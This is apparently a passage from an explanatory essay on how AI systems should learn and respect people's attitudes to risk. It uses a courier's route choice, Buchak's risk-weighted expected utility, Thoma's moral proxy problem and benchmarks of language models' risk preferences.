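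Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. They say they reinterpret answers only in situations where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. But they also mention sensitivity to losses as a possible distortion, and some people may endorse their own sensitivity to losses on reflection.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

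The opposite approach is to keep the model and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this by having people compare short clips from a delivery game. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50.

Suppose a van starts ten moves from its destination. In clip A, it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends up eleven moves away. In clip B, it makes three moves straight towards the destination. The *partial return* model, which most developers use, adds up the points within each clip, giving −1 for A and −3 for B. The *regret* model measures how much each clip reduces the best total the van can still achieve, which falls from 40 to 38 in A and stays at 40 in B. With β = 1, the partial return model predicts that people prefer A 88 per cent of the time,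 and the regret model predicts that they prefer B equally often.

The researchers taught everyone the points system, then tried to move people's answers towards one model or the other.

| Intervention | People in each group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score under the model | 39 to 43 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Train people to use the model | 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes, p < 0.01 |
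| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | no clear change |
| Change only the question | 9 | slightly, p < 0.05 | slightly, not significant |

The changed question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage answers based on partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage answers based on regret. The inferred rewards usually led to better play after these interventions, although training people to use partial return in the original game made the rewards worse. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third model significantly moved answers towards regret instead. Showing scores is impractical in ordinary use because it requires knowing the reward in advance.

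One objection is that this changes people to suit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their wants into answers, not the wants themselves. They add that every way of asking a question influences the answer, so leaving the interface alone is not neutral.

The reply is convincing for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own experiments, because they gave everyone the same goal and could check the inferred reward against it. That check is impossible when people bring their own goals. The researchers do not test attitudes to risk, but suggest that their methods might extend to them. A courier who had learned to compare roads by average time would fit the risk-neutral model perfectly, and the observer could no longer tell that the courier had once been cautious.

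## Is a person's attitude to risk a mistake or a preference?

Even if we knew exactly why the courier avoids the shortcut, we would still have to decide which road a navigation system should choose for the courier. The system could choose as the courier would. It could treat the caution as an error and minimise average time. Or it could keep the courier's dislike of very long trips but correct any false belief about how often they happen.

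Suppose the courier thinks the shortcut jams on 15 per cent of trips, when it actually jams on 10 per cent, and also gives the longest possible time an extra weight of 0.039. The courier then treats the shortcut as a 32.8-minute trip, as before.

| Policy | The shortcut counts as | Road chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the belief and the extra weight | 32.8 minutes | motorway |
| Correct the belief, keep the extra weight | 29.5 minutes | shortcut |
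| Correct the belief, drop the extra weight | 27 minutes | shortcut |

Correcting the belief is enough to change the choice of road here. If the motorway took 29 minutes instead of 30, a system that kept the extra weight would still use it, while one that minimised average time would not.

Hardly anyone wants to be wrong about traffic, so one compromise is to correct only a person's false beliefs. This doesn't settle how to treat a courier who knows the true rate of jams but still gives a jam more weight than its probability, as in prospect theory. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the extra weight is itself a mistake.

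### The case for expected utility

Expected utility theory rules out any such extra weight. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that one can read the theory's axioms as descriptions of how people choose or as recommendations. People who break an axiom show that it is a bad description, but it may still be a good recommendation.

The independence axiom is the one that Allais's choices violate. To see its appeal, imagine a bag of 100 numbered tickets and a choice between a certain $100 and this gamble:

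| Ticket | Gamble pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $200 |
| 12 to 100 | $100 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay $100 either way, so it seems they should not affect the choice. Only the first eleven tickets should matter.

Now take a cautious person who values any gamble at the average of the *worse* of two independent draws. They value this one at $99.01, although it pays $109 on average. A trader can exploit them:

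1. The person starts with the gamble and pays 50 cents to exchange it for the certain $100.
2. The trader draws a ticket and reveals only whether its number is above 11. If it is, the person receives $100, exactly what the gamble would have paid, and has lost 50 cents.
3. If the number is 11 or lower, the gamble has become a 10 in 11 chance of $200, which the person values at $165. They pay another 50 cents to get it back.

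Whichever ticket is drawn, the person ends up with what the original gamble would have paid, minus 50 cents or a dollar. Someone who maximises expected utility never loses money this way, because the last 89 tickets don't affect which option they prefer.

The trap only works on people who do not look ahead. A person who foresees the second exchange will refuse the first, but this leaves them with the gamble when they would rather have had the certain $100. A person who can stick to a plan will keep the $100.

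### Buchak's defence

The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that such people can be perfectly rational. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), Buchak summarises the alternative theory, *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU). It ranks the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and values a gamble at

REU = u(x₁) + Σᵢ r(pᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum starts at i = 2 and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The person is sure of at least the worst outcome, and each further term is a possible improvement on it. The *risk function* r sets how much an improvement counts when it is not certain. It never decreases, and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

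Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failing (utility 1), a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so the standard theory recommends it by a hair. With r(p) = p², its value is

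1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

and the person takes the stable job. With r(p) = √p the start-up is worth 4.88. Two people can therefore agree on how good every outcome is and how likely, and still choose differently.

The squared function is the "worse of two draws" rule from the bag of tickets. Under this rule, the courier's shortcut counts as 33.3 minutes. The courier's own rule also fits the formula, with r(p) = 0.908p for every p below 1.

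Buchak's main argument is that utilities and probabilities don't settle how far someone pursuing several possible goods should trade a guarantee of something moderate against a chance of something better. Each person has to decide that, and even a person who maximises expected utility has done so, by choosing r(p) = p. Buchak also proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, weaker than the standard ones, behaves as if they had one probability function, one risk function and one utility function (apart from its scale and zero point). An observer who knew enough of the courier's preferences could therefore separate how much the courier minds a jam from how much weight the courier gives it. The proof doesn't show that the weight is rational, because people can still dispute which axioms a rational person has to obey.

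One reply is to count the risk as part of the outcomes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes this traditional approach, in which utilities include the distress of taking a chance. Winning nothing after giving up a certain million is then worse than winning nothing in a lottery one expected to lose, and Allais's choices become consistent with expected utility. Buchak denies that risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is just expected utility with more complicated outcomes. The difference matters in practice, because a navigation system could remove the courier's worry by taking the shortcut without mentioning the risk, but this would not help if the courier objects to the gamble itself.

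Armendt discusses in *On Risk and Rationality* whether one risk function should apply to everything a person does. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a large German survey in which a single factor explained about 60 per cent of the variation in people's willingness to take risks across areas such as driving, health and money. If a system learned a courier's attitude to risk from road choices, that attitude would be only a rough guide to investing the courier's savings.

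### One courier or ten thousand

A human courier chooses one trip at a time, but a navigation system may choose for thousands of people. Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this changes what counts as reasonable. Thoma's *moral proxy problem* is the question of whether such a system acts for the individual user or for the designer or regulator who controls all its choices at once.

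In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who decides 100 such cases in advance can save exactly 100 people by always choosing the certain rescue, or about 150 by always choosing the risky one, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

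The courier's roads give the same result, if jams on different trips are independent.

| Trips | Motorway, total | Shortcut, expected total | Chance that the shortcut takes longer in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 10% |
| 100 | 50 hours | 45 hours | 7% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 hours | 4,500 hours | below 1 in 10³⁹ |

Over 10,000 trips, the motorway takes 30,000 minutes longer on average, and its protection against a worse total has no value. Thoma concludes that a designer who considers the choices together should make the system risk neutral in each one.

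The result depends heavily on the delays being independent. If 10,000 couriers use the same shortcut on the same morning, one jam delays them all, and the chance of a longer total time is 10 per cent again. The system could even cause the jam by sending everyone the same way. Once the chance of a jam passes 14.3 per cent, the shortcut is slower on average too.

It also matters who bears the delays. A firm that pays for every hour on the road cares about the total time. If 10,000 different people make one trip each, about 1,000 of them get stuck in a jam, and they don't benefit from the time the others save. Thoma acknowledges that the designer's rule does not change the outcomes or probabilities that any one user faces, so a cautious user has no reason of their own to accept it.

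A single courier's attitudes can conflict in a similar way, as they can under prospect theory. With r(p) = p², 100 shortcuts judged together count as about 28.2 minutes each, so a courier who refuses the shortcut every morning would accept a hundred of them as a bundle. Thoma notes that this common pattern is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. In the abstract for a Global Priorities Institute seminar, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma adds that the theory rules out such inconsistency but doesn't identify which attitude should change. A system that "corrects" the courier must therefore decide whether the mistake is refusing the single shortcut or accepting the bundle.

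Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If systems act for individual users, the overall outcomes will almost certainly be worse, and regulators would have to tolerate this. Systems that act for designers will make choices that their users reject even after careful thought, in matters where companies and governments previously had no say. Thoma points out that engineers usually build systems to maximise the expected value of some objective, and so tacitly treat them as acting for designers. The alternative would be to let each user adjust the system's attitude to risk.

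### Agents that act for a user

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these questions to AI agents that book travel, invest money or send messages with little supervision. They contrast two designs. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* comes with an attitude to risk that its developer has set, and the user picks from a menu.

The choice depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious saver learns that an adviser secretly staked their pension on a wild bet and won. If the saver values caution only as a means of getting money, they have lost nothing. But if caution matters to them in itself, they will object to the bet whatever its result, and this view of caution favours the proxy.

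Clatterbuck and colleagues nevertheless lean towards tools, because developers can rule out reckless settings and because an individual's attitude is hard to learn precisely. Different methods of measuring risk aversion don't even rank people in the same order. However, people's own ratings of their general willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, predict their behaviour fairly well. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using this rating to place each user in a rough category, then adjusting it separately for each kind of decision. For example, a travel agent might get an average user to the airport three hours before an international flight, and the most cautious users six hours before.

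A developer still needs a default for users whose attitude to risk is unknown. Buchak recommends the most cautious attitude within reason. For example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken should ask the passengers before driving them, but can have the belts repaired without asking, even if that makes them late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule already assumes caution, because it gives losses more weight than missed gains. They cite a broker's comparison of model portfolios from 1970 to 2014, in which $10,000 grew to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and $892,028 in the aggressive one. The largest losses during that period were 14 and 44 per cent respectively. A saver placed in the conservative portfolio by default could also reasonably complain about the missed gains.

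A language model can have a default attitude to risk even if its developers didn't choose one. In a follow-up, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to choose between a certain number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The table shows the certain amount at which three of the models switched from the gamble to the certain option. A risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5, and lower numbers mean more caution.

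| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves, and the other four showed no meaningful difference. None of the models knew anything about the person, so none was deferring to a particular user, and the extra caution reflects at most a guess about people in general. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that newer models tend to be closer to risk neutral, so a cautious user may find that the typical agent takes more risk than they would.

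Developers can change these attitudes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3.1, towards chosen levels of risk aversion in a portfolio task. When the target was 0.0045, the model's choices after fine-tuning implied a level of 0.0046. Building a chosen attitude into a model therefore seems feasible, at least for one narrow task, but finding out which attitude the user would want is harder.

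### Evidence of endorsement

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish the preferences people state, those their behaviour reveals, and the "deep" preferences that fit their lasting values. The record of trips shows only what the courier does. To learn whether the courier endorses this behaviour, an observer has to provide information or change when the courier chooses, and see whether the choice changes.

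| Test | Caution the courier endorses | Caution the courier regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Show the true rate of jams | keeps to the motorway | may switch |
| Show the totals for 100 trips | keeps to the motorway | switches, and stays switched |
| Ask the night before which road the system should take | asks for the motorway | asks for the shortcut |

These tests can also show which part of the caution to keep. A courier who switches after seeing the traffic records had a false belief about the odds, while one who switches only after seeing the totals knew the odds but had been judging each trip in isolation. The tests should use real trips, because Holt and Laury's participants were much less cautious about large prizes when the prizes were imaginary.

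Regret after a jam is weak evidence by itself, since anyone stuck for 90 minutes wishes they had taken the other route. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result an agent could state how likely that result had been and ask whether the user still wants decisions like these. This helps the user judge the decision rather than the luck. Asking after good trips too would be better still, because a courier who approves of the shortcut after every clear run and rejects it after every jam is reacting to results and has not endorsed either policy.

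An explanation can also create the preference it is supposed to reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of people who are argued out of their answer to Allais's problem. An observer could guard against this by giving the courier the strongest argument for each road, in random order, and asking again a month later. Trusting the later answer over the earlier one is still a normative assumption, though a mild one. If the answer depends on which argument came last, the courier may have no settled attitude to respect, and the system's designer has to choose a default again.
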